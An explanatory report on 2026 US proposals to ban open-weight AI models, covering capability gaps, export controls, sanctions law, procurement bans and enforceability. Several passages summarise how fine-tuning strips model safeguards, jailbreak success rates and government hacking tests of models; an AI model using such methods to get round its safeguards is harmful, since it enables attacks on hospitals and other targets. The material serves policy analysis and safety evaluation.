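# Banning Open-Weight AI Models: The Arguments, the Law and the Effect on Defenders

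## Open-weight models and the proposals to ban them

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba make many of the strongest ones, but Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also publish some. During 2026, officials in Washington considered banning open-weight models from China, or at least the most capable of them. By early December, no law banned the American public from using them.

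### What a developer publishes

A language model takes text in the form of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and calculates a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and anyone who has them and the code that runs them has the model. Developers find the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of text, repeatedly comparing its predictions with what actually came next and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Kimi K3, the Moonshot model at the center of the American debate, has 2.8 trillion parameters (nearly all of them weights), according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

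The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private. Customers send requests over the internet to a provider's computers and receive answers. This arrangement is called hosting, and it lets the provider log requests, block some of them, change the price or cut a customer off. Many companies host open-weight models in the same way, but users can also download these models and modify them directly, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explained when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Users who do this don't depend on a commercial provider. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model and published the weights afterwards.

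Journalists and politicians often call these models "open-source", but most developers release less than that term implies. Open-source software comes with code that a programmer can read, understand and rebuild. Nobody can read trillions of weights that way, and developers usually withhold the training data and much of the method. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 survey. None came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The license may also limit the right to modify or redistribute a model, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

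Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on their own examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs far less than building a new model. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and hosting companies add filters for inputs and outputs. Downloaded weights come without the hosting company's filters, and further training can wear away the refusals. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, found some of GLM-5.2's defenses against trick prompts better than those of other Chinese open-weight models. It added that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however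 robust they are. In a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China, the committees' chairmen put the cost of removing the safeguards from a leading Z.ai model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies do it routinely, but distilling a competitor's closed model without permission is disputed. Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House have accused Chinese developers of this. The accusation is about how a company built its model and has no direct bearing on whether the weights are dangerous once published, but people in the American debate have raised the two complaints together.

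### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best closed models and the best open ones matters to both sides of the debate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the gap, dated December 3, 2026. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo led the American open models with 323 points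 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag on release day has not shrunk steadily over the years. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3, and 175 for Ergo on December 1. The method also leaves out models that the laboratories have built but not released, so the true lag is probably longer.

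Other tests give different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection from a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average at four months in May 2026. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. The two estimates use different benchmarks and cover different models, so a difference of a few months is unsurprising.

The general figure may be the wrong one for a security debate. Epoch AI found in October that, on hacking skills alone, the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier. The House chairmen conclude that a safe six-month margin no longer exists in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding, from September, that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a break-in) about as well as Mythos Preview, which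 Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch AI's figure suggests that a margin of about six months still existed in October, but it does not show that the margin was safe. Developers can also deliberately make a model weaker at hacking than its general ability would suggest, as Moonshot did by removing hacking-related training data from K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

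A model of this size is much easier to download than to run. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI, for serving it. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla concluded that the model is open but that most people who hold it cannot run it. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert roughly estimated in April 2026 that a model of eight trillion parameters would need on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. At the same price per chip, 64 of them would cost about $6,400 a day, or more than $2 million for a year of continuous use. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because newer chips cost more each and do more work.

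A volunteer who maintains free software does not have that money, though a bank or a successful criminal gang does. But the yearly figure overstates the barrier for anyone who needs the model only briefly. At that rate an hour costs under $300, and a hosting company will sell single answers for much less. Smaller open models need far less hardware but are somewhat less capable. In Mozilla's figures, the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

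### From Hawley's bill to Kimi K3

Proposals for a ban predate the models that made the issue urgent. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China's, including imports. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes the 2026 proposals as echoing that bill. The Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules against Chinese open models that same summer, but administration advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Axios reported this based on unnamed sources, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

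In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its two newest closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release (The National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). A developer could not suspend access to an open-weight model of similar strength after releasing it. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) wrote on July 12 that many sources were describing White House talks about an executive order on open models. He stressed that none of it was official and thought the order would probably apply only to Chinese models and government users. He feared that the next step would be a ban or an indefinite delay for any open model well above the level of GLM-5.2, and he expected a model that strong within six months.

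Moonshot launched Kimi K3 four days later. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that it ranked third on one independent index of general ability, second on another and first in a comparison of front-end coding. Moonshot itself said the model still trailed the strongest closed ones. Policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the weights by July 27.

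Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than its general rankings suggested. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models with their safeguards switched off, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On 41 tasks built from real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, which the best models did on about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The model that revived talk of a ban was therefore well behind the best models in the skill that most worried security officials. Its price, general ability and origin probably did more to cause the alarm.

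About a week after the launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." The Entity List names foreign organizations to which Americans may not export certain technology without a license. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Uren notes that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that distillation could not explain away the model's performance.

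Neither official proposed in those statements to forbid Americans to run a model. Reports of a possible ban came from unnamed sources. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A selective ban would leave most open-weight models available, but officials would need a criterion for choosing which models to ban, such as country of origin, developer or score on some test. Hacking tests alone would have been an awkward basis for singling out Kimi K3.

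In August the same newspaper reported that cabinet-level officials had debated a wider set of options: sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Its sources were five unnamed people. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays that the administration backed off for the time being after protests from technology companies, some of them in a joint public letter, and turned to making American models more competitive.

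### The position in December 2026

The measures that followed were milder. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) confirms that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Z.ai was already on the list, and Americans still used its models, so a listing falls well short of a ban. On November 18 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that the administration was considering a rule to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The report, carried in The Straits Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, adds that officials had so far stopped short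 of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

Two days later the House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, went further. They want to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Department of Homeland Security order already imposes one narrow ban of this kind, keeping DeepSeek's technology out of the systems of federal civilian agencies. But federal practice is inconsistent. The Straits Times also mentions a federal website that used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

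Both chairmen are Republicans, and Democrats won the House and the Senate in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect the new majority to take up AI but do not yet know how. China may also restrict the supply of its open-weight models. Its draft export rules from October would cover advanced models that meet certain thresholds, including one of two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 exceeds.

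A ban remains a proposal. Its opponents say it would be legally doubtful, because publishing weights may count as speech under the First Amendment and because Congress wrote the available trade and sanctions powers for other purposes. They also say it would leave most defenders, from hospital security teams to public-health laboratories, ignorant of what the technology can do. Lambert made a version of this argument in Interconnects in April, when Anthropic had opened Mythos to only a few partners, writing that strong open models make it easier for outsiders to judge the danger. But the claim about ignorance combines loss of access with loss of awareness. A hospital barred from running a model loses access to it, while whether its staff also lose awareness of what an attacker could do with the model depends on what others test, publish and pass on.

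## What a ban could forbid, under which powers, and how far it could be enforced

People use the word "ban" for at least five different measures. A publication ban stops developers from releasing weights. A use ban stops anyone from running certain models, whoever published them. A hosting ban stops companies from storing, distributing or serving certain models for others. A government ban covers the models that public agencies buy and run, and those that contractors use when working for them. An import or transaction ban stops Americans from bringing in foreign models or doing business with the companies that make them.

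Of the five measures, the federal government has adopted only the government ban, and its civilian order names only one developer, DeepSeek. The other four would need a new law or existing laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The table lists the existing power that comes closest to supporting each measure. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

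| Measure | Who has to obey | Closest existing power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication ban | American developers | Export controls | Published technology is exempt, and developers in China are out of reach |
| Use ban | Anyone in the US who runs the model | IEEPA, at a stretch | An exemption for informational materials; private use is hard to detect |
| Hosting ban | Cloud companies and download sites | Commerce Department rules on foreign information technology | The rules depend on IEEPA and cover only foreign technology |
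| Government ban | Agencies and their contractors | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Most private organizations are outside it |
| Import or transaction ban | American customers and partners of foreign developers | IEEPA sanctions, or the same Commerce rules | Free downloads may be exempt |

### Export controls

Export controls are the quickest of these powers to use and the worst suited to foreign models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them under a 2018 act of Congress. Its regulations require a license for certain transfers of goods, software and technology out of the United States, from one foreign country to another, or between parties inside a foreign country. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An American who downloads Kimi K3 does none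 of these things, because the download brings the weights into the United States. Officials nevertheless floated using export controls against foreign models in July 2026, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls it "puzzling" to impose export controls on imports.

The export regulations are better suited to banning publication by American developers, because posting weights on a public website sends them to every country at once. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. But section 734.7 exempts anything its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, so weights published on those terms fall outside the regulations. A developer that has not yet published its weights has a weaker claim to the exemption, though it could argue that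 the exemption protects the act of publishing.

Commerce wrote that exemption and could narrow it. But requiring a license before publication is a prior restraint, and a First Amendment challenge would follow. Restricting publication would also bring less benefit than it once did. In *Policy Approaches*, NTIA, Commerce's telecommunications agency, listed among the advantages that rival countries might find it harder to build on the models. That mattered more when American developers led in open models.

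Commerce did once write a rule for weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it created an export category, numbered 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Sending them to any country would require a license. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) lists three exclusions:

- published weights;
- closed models built on published weights, as long as the additional training stayed under 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher;
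- closed models that had taken less computing to train than the largest published one.

Under the last exclusion, each larger open release would have freed more closed models from control. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule "largely symbolic" because of the exemptions, and Commerce did not believe any existing model was large enough to qualify.

The rule also covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used American chips. Commerce would therefore have had jurisdiction over a very large Chinese model trained on those chips while its weights were secret, but would have lost it once the developer published them. This makes more sense as a way to keep rivals from obtaining the best American models, which was closer to the rule's purpose. It is backward as a way to limit dangerous models, because publication makes a model available to everyone.

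The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations. Congress's auditors later concluded that the announcement was itself a rule and that the administration should have submitted it to Congress, according to The National Law Review. Commerce removed the text in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This eliminated the only export category written for model weights.

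Commerce can also act without writing a rule, by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a license. It used such a letter in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China, and according to The National Law Review, the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors. In June 2026 it used another against Anthropic's newest hosted models. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, called that letter "standardless". According to Harvard Law Review, the letter's legal basis is uncertain because customers who query a hosted model never receive the model itself.

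That objection would not help an American developer who received a letter before publishing weights, since a download does hand over the model. A letter sent after publication would achieve little, and one sent to Moonshot would be very hard to enforce.

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to obtain American chips and tools, but it would not stop Americans from using its models either. Americans still use models from Z.ai, which is already listed. However, cautious legal departments may avoid a listed company's models even where the law allows them. Foreign policy has probably held officials back more than legal doubt has. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved the additions but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

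Export controls give Washington some influence over Chinese models before publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One of these is computing power, because some Chinese developers train their models in rented data centers outside China. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center they know is giving a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, which rate about 15,800 units each.

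The effect could be large. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule and might slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. These claims come from unnamed people, and GLM-5.5 was due in November, so a rule that took effect on the 19th is unlikely to explain all of its delay. A consultant told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use Chinese chips.

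The rule may not survive a lawsuit either. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules. The bureau had also urged Congress to pass a bill granting this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A limit on training also would not affect models that have already been released.

### Sanctions and import rules

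IEEPA is a more natural basis for a ban on foreign models because it covers imports as well as exports. Once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. If the Treasury Department imposed full sanctions on Moonshot, American companies could not pay for its hosted service, buy support from it or commission a custom version. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese approach as giving the weights away and selling the products around them, so sanctions would hurt the company by reducing its revenue from those products.

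Sanctions would do much less to restrict the weights themselves. An American user's lawyer could first question what interest a developer still has in a file it has released publicly. Z.ai has little remaining interest in GLM-5.2, because it released the model under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and resell it.

The larger obstacle is IEEPA's Berman Amendment of 1988, which denies the president any power under the act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials". Congress gave publications, films and recordings as examples, and later added that the exemption applies regardless of format. Harvard Law Review describes a parallel exemption in the sanctions rules as covering material that already exists, which fits a finished set of weights better than a hosted service. Whether the amendment covers weights is unsettled. The government's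 best argument that it doesn't is probably that Congress had in mind things people read, watch or listen to, while weights work more like a machine.

In 2020 two federal judges, in *TikTok v. Trump* and *Marland v. Trump*, blocked Commerce Department restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok, partly because the exemption covers the videos and other informational materials its users share. The rulings give opponents of a model ban some support, but TikTok's users were plainly exchanging films and pictures, and model weights fit the exemption less clearly.

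The Supreme Court set a newer limit in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling matters less for a model ban than for a tariff, because a ban is a prohibition and the act expressly mentions prohibiting transactions. But the Court was unwilling to read a vast economic power into general words, and a president who used IEEPA to decide which software American companies may run would have to answer that argument.

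For imports, the closest existing powers are in the Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology, which grew out of a 2019 executive order. The department can prohibit transactions in technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, including China, if it finds an undue or unacceptable risk. In 2024 it used these rules to stop Kaspersky, a Russian security company, from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. Customers who kept using old copies faced no penalty.

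A similar order could forbid American cloud companies from serving Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, the administration has explored a related executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on companies hosting Chinese models. Kaspersky was easier to target because it had an American subsidiary and paying customers. Antivirus software also becomes less effective without updates, whereas Kimi K3's weights keep working without Moonshot's help. The Commerce rules also rest on IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment limits them too.

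A Just Security article recommends taking complaints about distillation to the International Trade Commission instead. The commission can block imports of goods that infringe American intellectual property, and the article describes it as "fully empowered" to act. That is doubtful for downloaded models, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the commission's authority covers physical articles and not data sent over the internet.

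### Government purchases

The government has far more freedom over what it buys. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a council of agencies reviews suppliers and recommends exclusions. Homeland Security then decides whether to order them for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

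Homeland Security issued its DeepSeek order in July 2026 and published it in October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from the order's date to request exceptions, a period that ended before the order was published. Contractors must find out whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used DeepSeek products on civilian contracts, and report any within three business days of identifying them, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) confirms that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek products.

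The reasons behind the order fit DeepSeek's hosted service better than its weights. Most concern data: the company stores information in China, collects users' personal details and could have to hand over what federal employees type. An agency that runs the weights on its own isolated computer sends DeepSeek no data. The department also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, a risk that would apply to downloaded weights. But the supporting evidence quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* concerns flaws in the company's iPhone app.

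States have also restricted the use of DeepSeek. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state executive order that bars employees from using DeepSeek's AI on state devices and bars anyone from using it over state-run wireless networks.

Purchasing decisions can still end up in court. In February 2026 a presidential directive ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court blocked parts of the action a month later, The National Law Review reports.

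### What Congress could add

A general ban on using open-weight models would probably need a new statute. Among existing laws, IEEPA comes closest to authorizing one because it covers the use of foreign property, but it would be a weak basis for forbidding someone to run a file already on their own computer.

Congress has already passed a hosting ban that could serve as a model. After the TikTok orders failed in court, it passed a law in 2024 that forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute or support the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A similar statute for open-weight models would not depend on IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment would not block it, though the constitutional question would remain. The statute would also bind a few large companies that are easy to find. But the government may not enforce such a law. President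 Trump postponed enforcement of the TikTok law several times.

The existing bills differ mostly in how they define what to ban. Hawley's bill goes by country of origin. A narrower Senate bill would remove DeepSeek from executive agencies. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, that bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the fund behind the company, or from an entity High Flyer owns. An American product built on DeepSeek's weights seems to fall outside that definition.

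The main alternative to restricting models by country of origin is to restrict them by test results. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. A proposal in Just Security would then allow any model onto the American market, Chinese or not, once it had passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Sophie's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* likewise proposes that most of its restrictions apply only after a finding of unacceptable risk, for example after standardized tests.

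A criterion based on danger is easier to defend than one based on nationality, and it would cover a dangerous American model too. But it is harder to apply, because somebody has to set the passing score. Users can also retrain published weights, so they may be using a different version from the one that passed.

### A hospital with an altered Chinese model

Suppose an American company fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models to sort security alerts and sells it to a private hospital, which runs it on its own server. It is not simple to tell whether any of the measures would cover that model. The Atlantic Council raised a similar question about an American startup that improves a Chinese model.

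A publication ban would not affect the hospital, because Alibaba published the weights in China. Putting Alibaba on the Entity List would not affect it either, because the hospital sends Alibaba nothing. A hosting ban would matter only if the vendor served the model from a cloud or could no longer download new versions to work on. Such a ban could lead the hospital to keep the model in-house, where it is harder for outsiders to see.

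Under a transaction ban, the hospital could say that its only contract is with an American company, so officials would have to write the rule to cover the weights under every later owner. Under sanctions, they would also have to argue that Alibaba still has an interest in a file that it gave away and someone else changed.

If the vendor had started from a DeepSeek model instead, whether the government ban applied would depend on the kind of hospital. The Homeland Security order covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so a veterans' hospital, which belongs to a civilian agency, would have to remove the product. A private hospital would have to remove it only if it used it in work under a federal civilian contract. Treating Medicare patients would probably not count, because the clauses concern procurement. A military hospital might be able to keep the product.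 Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the civilian order defines the banned products more broadly than the Pentagon and intelligence orders do.

Only a use ban would bind the private hospital directly, and it would be difficult to decide which models count as Chinese. The abandoned 2025 rule had a numerical test for a similar question, based on how much further training a published model had received. Fine-tuning for one task would normally fall far below such a threshold, so the altered Qwen would still count as Alibaba's.

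A strict definition would cover many products. Alibaba's Qwen family is the base of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to The National Law Review. K2 Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates, is also built on Qwen. A looser definition would let a vendor avoid the ban by training a model a little more and renaming it.

Inspectors would then have to find the model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so someone with both sets of weights can often tell that one came from the other. But the hospital may never have been told which model its vendor started from, and if the vendor keeps its altered weights private, inspectors may be unable to compare them without a legal order. Disclosure rules like those the administration was considering in November would help, at least with honest vendors.

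Once the hospital knew the product was illegal, it would almost certainly stop using it. It has lawyers, insurers and regulators, and little reason to risk a penalty over a tool for sorting alerts.

### Whether a ban would stop anyone

Opponents often say that a ban is pointless because nobody can recall published weights. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who wrote that weights spread worldwide within minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, has replied that the government can make companies and cloud hosts comply.

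A US ban could be enforced against some users of open-weight models but not others. No American order can delete the copies of Kimi K3 on disks around the world, but most organizations that use a model that size rent it from a host. MacCarthy points out that people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach. A ban would remove these routes, which are the easiest, but people could still use file-sharing networks, Chinese download sites and foreign cloud companies.

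Officials might not need a binding rule to change what large companies do. Dean Ball of OpenAI predicted that the government would create just enough regulatory risk to make every regulated business back off, according to The Decoder. He also saw a danger in going too far, because startups would move to "sketchier providers" if the big cloud companies stopped serving Chinese models.

MacCarthy compares the claim that a ban is pointless to the American slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many governments banned guns anyway, MacCarthy argues, and made the public safer. They also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, knowing that some people will break those laws. This is a good answer to the objection that a law must stop everybody to be worth passing. But MacCarthy is defending a ban on models that fail a safety test, and opposes banning open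 models as such.

The comparison with guns has limits. Someone has to manufacture each gun, and each seizure reduces the supply, but people anywhere can duplicate a single surviving copy of a model at almost no cost. Pirated films are a closer comparison in this respect because they are just as easy to copy. Lawful services took them down, and copies kept circulating elsewhere. Guns also mostly harm people near the shooter, so a country protects its population by removing them from its territory. But a hacker abroad can use a model to attack an American hospital without bringing the model into the United States.

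The largest models resemble guns in that running them takes physical equipment, and large sets of specialized chips are easier to track than files. But tracking large sets of chips doesn't help officials control smaller models that run on a single chip, and it becomes less useful as hardware improves.

A ban would therefore probably affect hospitals, banks and cloud companies most, startups and amateurs inside the country somewhat, and a criminal group abroad with its own chips or a willing foreign host very little. How well it protects against attacks depends on where the attackers are. It could do a fair amount against a careless or impulsive person in the United States who would otherwise have rented the model by the hour, but it would do almost nothing against state-backed hackers.

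MacCarthy accepts that the real enforcement problem is users and computers outside American jurisdiction, and proposes cooperating with China on a few shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Chinese government could order Moonshot not to publish its model weights, which the US government cannot do.

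## The case for restricting open weights

Many people who favor limits on open-weight models have no objection to openness in general. They worry that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up its best means of stopping misuse, and that this matters more as models become more capable. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) made an early version of the argument, warning about harms that developers "would be powerless to backtrack". The argument has six steps:

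1. Nobody can withdraw weights once a developer has published them.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own computers.
4. Capable models give attackers real help.
5. In some fields, attackers can use that help faster than defenders can respond.
6. Above some level of capability, publishing a model's weights therefore does more harm than good.

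The first five steps alone do not establish the conclusion, because a release can help attackers and still do more good than harm. The argument also needs an estimate of what everyone else would lose if the developer kept the weights private. It is an argument against publishing weights, but most of the measures Washington discussed in 2026 would have restricted use, hosting or trade.

### Publication is permanent

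Hardly anyone disputes that developers cannot recall model weights once they are released, although the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a model from sites such as Hugging Face deters many casual users. The surviving copies also make flaws difficult to repair. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it.

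The same thing happened with ARTEX, a program that lets a language model operate hacking tools. Its developer took the code down in October 2026 because attackers were misusing it, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

Developers cannot recall weights once they publish them, which is a reason to delay release when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards. Waiting is only useful if the developer learns something or defenders fix something in the meantime.

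A published model also becomes less dangerous over time, at least for hacking. The flaws that GLM-5.2 can find today will matter less once software makers fix them and users install the updates. This is less reassuring in biology, because vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates.

### How easily users can remove safeguards

Researchers have so far had little success in building safeguards that survive tampering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in an *International AI Safety Report* update that a small amount of further training could reverse several of these techniques, and they judged the protections for open-weight models immature. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether further training could remove the model's safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace,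 Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model until it refused almost no harmful requests, without losing its general abilities.

Some models help with hacking before anyone has tampered with them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that called for exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The nonprofit SaferAI saw no refusals on its own hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

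Safeguards on closed models fail too. The update by Bengio and colleagues reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past them about half the time. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than $0.20 to compromise the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it through the company's paid service.

But the developer of a closed model can respond to such attempts by fixing the weakness or suspending the account, and this seems to deter some attackers. Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, said that Chinese hackers want Western models but find their stricter safeguards much harder to bypass, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

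A developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing the safeguards would expose little. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report cites research in which filtering the training data worked ten times better against harmful fine-tuning than defenses added afterwards. But when OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained without that cut.

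Filtering is probably even harder for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Some Chinese developers are trying it anyway. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The protection this gives depends on how cheaply someone else can train the skills back in.

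### What monitoring prevents

Nobody can log the requests made to a private copy the way a hosting company can. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement with certain businesses that sell access to the model, but not for internal use. Moonshot may therefore never learn who runs the model privately.

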